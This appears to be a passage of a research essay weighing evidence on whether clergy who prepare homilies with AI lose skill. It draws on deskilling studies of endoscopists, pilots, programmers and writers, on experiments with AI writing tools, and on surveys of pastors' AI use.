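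## Do people who already have a skill lose it to AI?

People who already have a skill may lose it to AI, but the evidence is thin. Testing claim (a), that a priest who stops writing homilies gets worse at writing them, requires evidence about experts, which comes mainly from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. One study found that, when working without AI, these doctors did worse after it was introduced than before. Two similar studies found that they didn't.

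### Detection rates in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems analyse the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

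*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that adopted an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a relative fall of about a fifth. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

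The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A comment in the same journal, which Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

### What else could explain the fall

Only the use of AI in the later examinations was randomized, so the patients examined before and after AI was introduced could differ. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

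Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This was a bigger change and is harder to adjust for. The centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors weren't necessarily busier overall, since they had stopped screening, but they may have been seeing a different kind of patient. More than a third of the records don't give the reason for the examination. The records also don't show how long doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether they were rushing.

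The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, above the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same months but below the doctors' earlier unaided rate of 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors lost less skill than the headline figures imply, or none. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during those months would have helped, but the study didn't include one.

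Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed to the decline. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 points, far more than at the centres that started at about 22 per cent. Regression could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four.

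Even if the loss was real, it doesn't look much like a muscle wasting from disuse. The doctors still did 47 per cent of the examinations in the second period without AI, so they had plenty of unaided practice. Budzyń and colleagues think reliance on AI may have made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. That would be a change of habit, and people can presumably reverse a habit faster than they can rebuild a skill.

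The journal later published several replies. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals maintain the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. But reallocation would still be a loss of unaided detection, the subject of claim (a), even if that loss is easier to accept. In their own reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and a co-author describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

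### Two studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of them did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either.

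The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so any extra misses were probably among less serious growths, which the Norwegian measure was more likely to exclude.

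Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study can't show this, because it didn't measure unaided work during the AI phase. Its doctors may have got worse and then recovered, or they may never have got worse.

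A Japanese study is some evidence against a temporary loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination units from 2021 to 2023. The 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without AI, as in Poland. Their unaided detection didn't decline over the three years, and those who were good at it to begin with improved.

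Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide any skill they lost to AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers write that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, patients and method to support definite conclusions.

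There is even less evidence from other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

### Airline pilots and older automation

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of flying time, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Unlike AI such as ChatGPT, this automation consisted of autopilots, which move the controls, and flight computers, which follow a route the pilot entered in advance.

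With the automation off, the pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with all of it off. They had much more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, all but one made significant errors. Seven misjudged where a pilot who can't land has to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

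The researchers also secretly introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but were worse at working out what it was. Only nine of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 trusted them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

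This difference matters for homilies because almost everything a priest hands over to a chatbot is mental work. He still practises his delivery every Sunday, even when a chatbot wrote the text. The pattern matches general research on skill decay. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that well-learned hand-eye skills become automatic, while cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think".

But the study doesn't directly show that the pilots' skills had declined. It had no results from the same tests years earlier, and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Navigating by hand and diagnosing faults may simply be harder than holding a course. The evidence for a decline comes from the pilots' own reports. All 16 said they had received considerable training in the older method of navigation, and none said they still practised it.

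An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did measure change. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots whom they had trained to proficiency and then kept from flying for four months. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Because these pilots had stopped flying altogether, the results show how quickly mental skills can fade without practice, but not whether supervising a machine is enough to keep them.

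### How an expert might lose a skill

Researchers usually attribute deskilling to a combination of four changes. The first is less practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper about doctors, describes a shift from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it, which leaves fewer chances to practise and consolidate the skill. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that the harm comes from many such decisions adding up. A priest who uses AI only in weeks with a funeral may decide well each time, but in a large parish he could end up using it most weeks.

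The second is that people pay less attention while the machine works. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This is only a correlation in a small group, and some people may be both less attentive and worse at navigating. But there is similar evidence from colonoscopy. In a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the AI's markings when they should be searching for growths. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on.

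The third change is that people get less feedback on their own mistakes. A doctor who checks only the spots the AI flags doesn't find out which growths he would have missed alone. A priest who reads an AI draft before he has any ideas of his own can't find out whether his first idea would have been muddled. If the congregation looks bored, he learns something about the draft but little about his own writing. This is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

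Finally, people may not notice that they are getting worse, because the AI's contributions keep their finished work looking good. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians and others who work with AI described near-misses that they had never before connected with a loss of skill. One physicist reported sometimes doubting their own judgment even when they disagreed with the AI. That could be a symptom of declining skill or a sensible response to a tool that is often right.

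*AI as Teammate* takes a more optimistic view. It describes deskilling as the easiest of the harms it discusses to see and, in principle, to correct. An expert has a record of past performance, so later assessments will show a decline, and the remedy is to restore the missing practice. But this works only if someone keeps assessing the expert without AI. The Polish researchers could look for a decline because the centres had records of what each examination found, but parishes don't normally record how good their homilies are.

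Some of the four changes are probably easier to reverse than others. If a priest has only become less attentive, he might do better as soon as he knows he has to write alone. If he has missed years of practice, he will probably need a lot of it to recover. No study of AI seems to have recorded a loss of skill in experts and then tested whether the skill came back.

### Programmers and writers

Programmers adopted generative AI early and, like priests writing homilies, they start with an empty page. But research on experienced programmers has mostly measured their output or asked for their opinions. Xu and Medappa (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less original code. They were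 therefore practising less, which is the first step towards losing the skill, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at writing code.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. This study, too, recorded people's perceptions and did not test their skill. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the evidence on deskilling in software consists of industry data and self-reports, and that there is not yet evidence of cause and effect.

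Few AI researchers have looked for this kind of skill loss. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Such work is more likely to appear in medical and psychological journals, but the result helps explain why there is so little evidence about professions outside medicine and aviation.

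The evidence on experienced writers is even thinner. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) tests by survey whether people who collaborate with AI do less to maintain their skills than people who see it as a rival. It doesn't measure the skills. Respondents were asked about maintenance partly because professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed. But a writer can stop practising for a while without getting noticeably worse, so even accurate answers would be weak evidence of ability.

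A three-month field experiment on patent drafting, cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), comes closer. It tested whether AI assistance enhances or erodes expertise. Patent drafting is difficult, specialised writing, but its main aim is to define an invention precisely, so the skill overlaps only partly with preaching. Nobody appears to have followed experienced preachers, or people who write similar work, through months of AI use and then asked them to write without it.

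## Can AI be used without giving up the exercise?

People can use AI and still do most of the thinking, though many don't when an easier option is one click away. This matters for the fourth step of Leo's argument, which assumes that a priest who prepares his homilies with AI skips the exercise.

### The defence of offloading

People have always handed mental work to tools and used the freed effort for something else. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, and Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert published an influential account of it in 2016. Offloading can even help people learn. A 2015 study by Storm and Stone, cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), found that people learned new information better after saving what they had already studied.

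According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of Risko and Gilbert, people perform better while they have the tool, but their unaided memory and skill suffer for whatever they offloaded. People also often misjudge their own abilities when they decide whether to offload. The loss of memory and skill is limited to what they offload, which fits claim (a), that a priest gets worse at writing homilies, much better than claim (c), that he gets worse at thinking.

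In 2011, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this well-known result have repeatedly failed to replicate.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998 and argued that some tools are literally part of the mind. In their best-known example, which *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells, Inga and Otto are going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes down whatever he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. Their argument relies on the "parity principle" quoted in *Extended active inference*, under which a process outside the head is part of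 a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

If they are right, asking how well Otto remembers without his notebook makes as little sense as testing Inga with part of her brain switched off. A defender of AI could say the same about testing a priest without his chatbot.

Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, he argued in a 2025 paper with Smart and Clowes that language models that look things up in an outside store before they answer resemble the extended mind in how they are built and used. Margondai and colleagues are more doubtful. Clark and Chalmers required people to trust the tool automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook, but chatbots often give wrong answers in a confident tone, and a sensible user checks them. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people consult a chatbot and don't think with it in Clark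 and Chalmers's sense. Clark may not mind this objection much, since he evidently doesn't treat the original conditions as fixed. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) find that those conditions fit badly with smart homes and classrooms that adapt to people in the background.

But even if the theory is true, it doesn't answer Leo's argument. If Otto loses his notebook, he can't find the museum, and on Clark and Chalmers's view he has lost part of his mind. That makes dependence on a tool sound more serious. Otto also wrote the entries himself, whereas a priest who preaches a chatbot's text may never have thought through what it says.

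### What calculators did to arithmetic

Calculators are better evidence for the defence, because people once worried that they would ruin children's arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of classroom research, Hembree and Dessart's from 1986, which covered 79 studies, and Ellington's from 2003, which covered 54. Both found that calculators generally did no harm to pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills, and often improved them.

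These results came with conditions. Hembree and Dessart's conclusion was about pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching, which also gave them practice with pencil and paper. They also found an exception in the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the average pupil's basic skills. Ellington found improvements when pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. When pupils were tested without them, the results were mixed but showed no harm.

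So calculators did little damage to pupils who kept practising without them. This is reassuring for a priest who uses AI for some homilies and writes the rest himself, but much less so for one who stops writing. The fourth-grade result may be a fluke, since it is one exception among many comparisons. But many children of that age are still learning the written methods that a calculator replaces, so if the result is real, it fits claim (b), that a young priest who starts with AI never learns to write homilies.

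### One step or the whole composition

One obvious objection to the comparison with calculators is that a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum a word problem calls for, while a pupil with a chatbot can hand over the whole problem. Margondai and colleagues argue similarly that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. They treat the idea that this makes AI more harmful as a hypothesis with limited support.

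The difference is real, but it isn't enough to predict harm. In one experiment in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping things brief. Some then practised by improving a badly written job application letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the whole letter. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

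The AI group typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone, yet they wrote better letters afterwards (d = 0.38). The advantage was just as large a day later. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65 per cent expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

In another of their experiments, with 2,997 people, practising with AI improved the letters people later wrote unaided slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors did (d = 0.20). A further experiment suggests that the benefit came from seeing a good example, since people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool. This result fits poorly with the comparison to muscles, because watching someone else lift weights doesn't make a person stronger.

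The task suited AI unusually well, though. Practice lasted about four minutes, and a day later the people who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised, so they were a weak comparison for the AI group. The raters also marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. When other people judged whom they would rather interview, the gap between practising with AI and practising alone was small (54 against 50 per cent). And participants always started from an existing letter, so they never had to decide what to say, which is a large part of writing a homily.

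However, Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which AI help with creative tasks made people less creative when they later worked alone. A chatbot that does the whole task takes away practice but may provide a good example to learn from. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the person already knows. A seminarian who has rarely seen a well-built homily could learn more from one than a priest who has preached for thirty years.

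### Tools that leave the writing to the user

Some researchers have tried to build AI tools that leave the exercise to the user. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes one for actors, who often keep a journal in the voice of the character they are about to play. The tool, Actor's Note, writes none of the journal. It gives the actor three questions a day based on the script, and the questions change as rehearsals progress. Over 14 days, 29 professional and student actors wrote with the questions for one period and without help for another, in random order.

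With the questions, the actors found writing less of a burden, felt more motivated and used a wider vocabulary. The tool did none of the writing for them, but a good question makes it easier to start from a blank page. A priest could use a similar tool that asks what puzzles him about Sunday's Gospel, then write the homily himself.

Kang also reports a lasting effect, but the evidence for it is weak. After losing access to the tool, actors rated how much they still recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, and the average was 4.87 out of 7. Kang calls this a measure of "performance without the tool", but nobody tested whether the actors had become better at understanding a character. The study also had no group using a chatbot that writes, so it can't show that the tool's refusal to write produced the results.

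Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a chatbot that required people to contribute before it would write for them. The 398 participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. Some used an ordinary chatbot. Others used one that offered only guidance until their draft contained a position and an argument for it, after which it would write text for them. The second group spent longer writing (28 minutes against 23) and reported more effort. On average, text copied from the AI made up 27 per cent of their essays, compared with 47 per cent in the ordinary chatbot group.

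Everyone then judged eight short passages on the same topic without AI. Those who had been required to contribute first finished in 17 minutes rather than 22, but were not significantly more accurate. When they noticed an error, they were better at identifying its type, but across all the flawed passages this advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write another essay alone, so the experiment shows that people did more of the work, but not whether they became better writers.

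The benefit may also have come partly from waiting. Another group got the AI's writing mode after a delay, whether or not they had written anything, and they copied about as little AI text as those who had to contribute. This comparison is less reliable, because the researchers recruited the group separately and more than a third of its members finished before the writing mode became available. But if it holds, a priest might get much of the benefit just by waiting until later in the week to use the chatbot.

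Maier and colleagues tested unaided ability by having 704 people in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then do six more without AI. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave hints unless they explicitly asked for the answer. After each practice problem, some got feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both.

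| | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Correct in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people who got feedback asked for the full answer on about one problem in nine, and the rest on about one in six. On the test, those given feedback got about 66 per cent right and the others about 60 per cent. Maier and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the stricter and more common two-sided test, the difference in scores would narrowly miss significance. The points scheme had no significant effect on either outcome.

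The group given only AI did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, unlike in similar experiments by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for answers discouraged people from using them. Fewer than 40 per cent of this group ever asked for one, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants used the assistant mainly for answers. People who also got feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. The feedback seems to have prevented a small loss, but there is no sign that it made anyone better at fractions than ordinary practice would have.

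*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary writing lessons. In a first-year university course, 49 students revised essays for a week with a tool called VISAR. It maps an essay's argument and can suggest evidence, raise counterarguments or point out weak logic. It can also write a rough draft. In the 37 essays that an experienced teacher marked, students who asked for more suggestions tended to make clearer claims and support them better, while those who regenerated drafts more often tended to do worse on most measures.

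This fits the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it, but the students chose which features to use. Those with a muddled argument may have kept asking for new drafts because nothing they had was working. The study had no control group, and the teacher marked essays written with the tool, so the marks don't measure unaided writing. Fourteen students also took the same quiz about argument before and after the week, and their average score rose from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 8. But repeating the quiz could have raised their scores, as could the writing course they were taking, and someone can know that a counterargument needs an answer without being able to write one.

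### When the easy way is a click away

A priest doesn't need a special tool to work like this. Maier and colleagues mention that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have learning modes that use guiding questions. But he can switch the mode off at any time, and his congregation wouldn't know.

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, studied 885 programming students who had three problems to solve and an AI assistant that explained ideas without giving code. Students could remove that restriction by pressing a button marked "See Solution". Half pressed it at least once, and 14 per cent did so on all three problems. The share who wanted easy answers may be lower, since teachers had told students they were welcome to use the button, and some students said they were just curious.

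Students who pressed the solution button on every problem averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never pressed it. Weaker students need solutions more, so this doesn't show that the button harmed them. But it does suggest that the students who most need practice may be the most likely to skip it. Students also blamed time pressure, but the logs only partly support this explanation. Those who started on deadline day used the button about as often as those who started several days earlier. Only students who started on the first day used it noticeably less.

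People can also find a demanding assistant irritating. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026) randomly gave 132 programming students one of four assistants. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that could see the whole problem and their attempt but taught by asking questions. The ratings don't measure learning, but people tend to stop using tools they dislike. Kang's actors were happier with questions, perhaps because questions about a character's inner life have no correct answer for the AI to withhold. In this respect, a homily is more like the actor's journal than a programming problem.

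*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a chatbot that its author built for a university class of about fifteen, which taught by asking questions. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted answers, because an unrestricted chatbot was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's impression of a small class, but better design can't stop students from switching to another chatbot. Teachers don't always insist that the AI withhold direct answers, either. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), schoolteachers wrote their own instructions for an AI that would talk to their pupils, and only about a fifth of the instructions told it not to give direct answers.

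An experiment by Su and colleagues provides some more hopeful evidence. In it, 98 people earned access to the AI's writing mode by contributing first, and fewer than half of them then used it. Perhaps people who have already worked out what they think have less need for AI to write it for them. They were also paid to take part in a study, which may have made them more conscientious than they would be at home.

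### Avoiding AI, or avoiding one way of using it

If the muscle argument were Leo's only reason, his advice would be too broad, because it also rules out uses of AI that give a priest extra exercise, such as asking for objections to a finished draft. The argument supports the narrower advice that a priest shouldn't let AI do the parts of the work he wants to remain able to do himself.

The teacher with the class of fifteen borrows an idea from the writer Ted Chiang, telling students that homework is like going to the gym, not doing a job, and that using AI for it is like taking a forklift to the gym. A seminarian's practice homily is clearly an exercise of this kind. A parish priest's Sunday homily is harder to classify, because other people need the result but writing it may also be the only regular practice he gets.

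There is still a practical case for avoiding AI altogether. A priest who resolves to use it only for questions and criticism has to keep that resolution late on a Saturday, when he has written nothing and the chatbot would write the whole homily if he asked. A rule against any AI is simpler, and he can't break it gradually without noticing. Some people manage moderation well and others find abstinence easier, so the best policy may differ between priests. But this argument for a strict rule depends on people giving in to easy options, so it is closer to Leo's word "temptation" than to his comparison of the brain to a muscle.

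A priest who wants a compromise could write a full draft before he opens the chatbot. Su and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who thought up ideas alone before getting AI help had more original ideas than those who had AI from the start. But they also cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could make them worse at it when they had enough. A priest with two funerals and a wedding before Sunday may therefore preach better if he asks the chatbot early, though he will get less practice at writing.

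## How far does the evidence apply to a priest's weekly homily?

Nobody appears to have measured preaching skill or reasoning in clergy who use AI, so any prediction about priests has to rest on studies of students, programmers, doctors and pilots. Those studies apply to some parts of homily preparation much better than others, and a priest may use AI for only some of them.

### What preparing a homily involves

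Pope Francis's 2013 letter on spreading the Gospel, *Evangelii Gaudium*, advises priests on how to prepare a homily. The priest begins with prayer and close study of the biblical text. He looks at repeated words, the structure of the passage and the part each character plays, mainly to find its central message. Francis warns that without this effort the homily will be a collection of disconnected ideas. The priest next asks what the passage means for his own life, including what troubles him about it, and resists the temptation to apply it only to other people. Then he considers what his parishioners need to hear, and looks for language and images they will understand. An old teacher told Francis that a good homily should have "an idea, a sentiment, an image".

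Francis asks priests to set aside enough time every week, even if that leaves less for other important work, but he doesn't say how many hours. He also wrote, nine years before ChatGPT came out, that it is useless to read a biblical text in search of "quick, easy and immediate results".

The Congregation for Divine Worship's *Homiletic Directory* (2014), a Vatican manual for preachers, follows Francis closely and adds practical advice. It tells priests to consult commentaries, dictionaries and other scholarship, and suggests starting several days before Sunday so that events in the parish can shape the homily. It treats meditation on the readings, with the congregation in mind, as central to the preparation. So the Church already expects priests to rely on other people's work when they study the text, as they do when they look up a Greek word.

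| Step | What the priest practises | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the text | Close reading, comparing interpretations | Find or summarise commentaries |
| Prayer and meditation | Attention, honesty about himself | Suggest questions |
| Choosing one message | Judgment about what to leave out | Propose a message |
| Fitting it to the congregation | Imagining how particular people will hear it | Adapt the text to whatever he types about them |
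| Drafting | Ordering an argument, finding words and images | All of it |
| Delivery | Voice, timing, noticing when people are lost | Advise him beforehand |

*A Disembodied Gospel*, an essay in the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, opposes AI homilies but grants that AI could help to organise a homily, keep it short, and supply a story or a quotation from a saint.

A priest who asks a chatbot for a complete homily skips not only the drafting but also, perhaps without noticing, the choice of message. The homily will be about his parish only as far as he has described it to the chatbot. That would have bothered Leo, who, according to Mancini, told the priests that they must know their community in order to love it.

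The experiments apply best to drafting, since people in several of them wrote essays or letters. They are also somewhat relevant to studying a text, because Liu and colleagues tested reading comprehension and Mittal and colleagues compared ChatGPT with ordinary web searches. But hardly anyone has tested whether AI makes people worse at choosing one message or judging what a particular audience needs. It is also hard to imagine how to test unaided performance in prayer.

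### How many clergy use AI, and for what

Most of the figures come from American Protestants. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best sample. It reports a phone survey of 1,003 pastors in September 2025, based on a random sample from a list of all Protestant churches. The survey had no question about sermons, but 10 per cent of pastors said they regularly used AI for ministry and 32 per cent said they were experimenting with it, while 38 per cent were avoiding or ignoring it.

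Barna, a polling firm that specialises in religion, surveyed 442 Protestant pastors online in December 2025 for *New Research*, in partnership with Gloo, a technology company. It used quotas for church size, denomination and region. Half of the pastors used AI for brainstorming, 36 per cent for researching biblical or theological topics, and 24 per cent for writing or editing sermons. Only 13 per cent didn't use it at all.

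That puts the share of users at 87 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in Lifeway's survey three months earlier. Pastors' use of AI probably didn't grow that much in three months. People who answer online surveys are presumably more comfortable with technology than people who answer the phone. The wording of the question also matters. In Barna's *Technology for Missional Impact* (2026), another survey from late 2025, only 33 per cent of church leaders said their church was using AI. But when the survey listed particular uses, only 33 per cent chose "none", so many people who said no to the general question seem to have selected a specific use.

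In that survey, 17 per cent said their church used AI to develop sermons. Another 31 per cent ticked "creating written content", which included sermon outlines, newsletters and emails. People could tick both answers. Barna carried out the survey for Pushpay, which sells technology to churches. The sample is less reliable than Lifeway's because the 1,306 respondents came from the two firms' own networks.

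ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) gives the highest figure. It found that 64 per cent of preaching leaders had used AI at least once in sermon preparation, up from 43 per cent in 2024. The real figure is probably lower, because the organisers promote the use of AI in churches and don't say how they found their 509 respondents.

Barna also reports that sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, from 12 to 24 per cent, but acknowledges that the 12 per cent were pastors who felt comfortable using AI to write sermons, not pastors who did so. WYSU's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) reports that 43 per cent of pastors in the same 2024 survey saw merit in using AI for preparation and research. Many pastors evidently distinguish between using AI to research a sermon and using it to write one.

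None of these figures measures how many preachers have AI write the whole sermon. Barna's 24 per cent could include both a pastor who asks AI to shorten one paragraph and a pastor who preaches an AI-written sermon unchanged, and the muscle argument applies far more to the second.

The figures also don't show what Catholic priests do. *Technology for Missional Impact* included some priests, but Barna grouped them with Protestant senior pastors. *Attitudes of Catholic Clergies to the Application of ChatGPT* reports in-depth interviews with eleven Polish priests, which can show how priests think about the tool but not how many use it. Martínez-Bordiú (2026) writes in *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says* that the practice appears to be starting to spread among some clergy, and little more can be said. The Protestant figures may be a poor guide to what priests do.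 Homilies are supposed to be brief, so a priest has less to write than many pastors do, but he may also have a larger parish and less time.

### What advice priests get

Catholic advice on AI tends to welcome it as an assistant and reject it as a replacement. Pauline's *AI and Preaching*, a Catholic resource, offers preachers sample prompts for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and says they aren't meant to replace prayer, study or pastoral judgment. A workshop described in Seton Hall University's *Catholic Leaders Examine AI’s Role in Ministry* concluded that AI must always play a supportive role. In September 2025, five months before Leo's remark, the archbishop of Santiago, Chile, gathered about 60 priests to discuss whether they could legitimately rely on AI to prepare homilies (InfoVaticana, *Homilies written by ChatGPT?*, 2025).

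A priest will find it hard to tell whether his use of AI is "supportive." An AI-written outline helps him if he is stuck, but it also replaces his own attempt at one. Thomas Schlag, a Protestant theologian, has a more useful test in reformiert.'s *Die Frage ist, wer sich durchsetzt* (2026). He accepts that AI can help with ideas or structure, but he looks at when the preacher starts to think for himself and would like that to be as early as possible. A priest can check this by asking what he had worked out before he opened the chatbot.

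Barna reports that 64 per cent of church leaders surveyed for *Technology for Missional Impact* thought it important to have a policy on AI, but only 5 per cent said their church had one.

### Three priests over a year: an illustration

The priests and hours in this example are imaginary. Each priest has preached for fifteen years and gives 48 Sunday homilies a year. Father Adam writes his own, which takes him five hours a week. Father Ben works the same way but uses AI to find commentaries, which saves him half an hour. Father Carl asks AI for a finished draft, reads the Scripture passages for 15 minutes, and spends another 45 minutes editing and rehearsing.

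| Hours a year | Adam | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and praying over the passages | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| Finding and reading commentaries | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| Choosing a message and fitting it to the parish | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Drafting | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Editing and rehearsing | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 240 | 216 | 48 |

Ben spends 90 per cent as much time on homilies as Adam, and Carl spends 20 per cent, but the totals understate the difference. Ben still chooses 48 messages and writes 48 first drafts. Carl does neither, although he edits more than the others and may well get better at it. The totals would change if Adam were a quick writer who needed only two hours, but Carl would still write no first drafts.

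None of the four claims applies to Adam, since he doesn't use AI. His homilies could still get worse if he stopped reading, like the man Leo described who hadn't opened a book since the seminary.

The evidence gives little reason to expect any of the four from Ben either. People who offload a task tend to lose the skill they offload, so he may get slower at finding his way around a theological library. If he reads the commentaries AI finds for him, he still has to weigh scholars who disagree. He may lose more if he reads only an AI summary, because he skips that work. He is also less likely to notice when the summary is wrong. In Lifeway Research's survey, 81 per cent of pastors were concerned that it is hard to make sure AI tools use only reliable sources.

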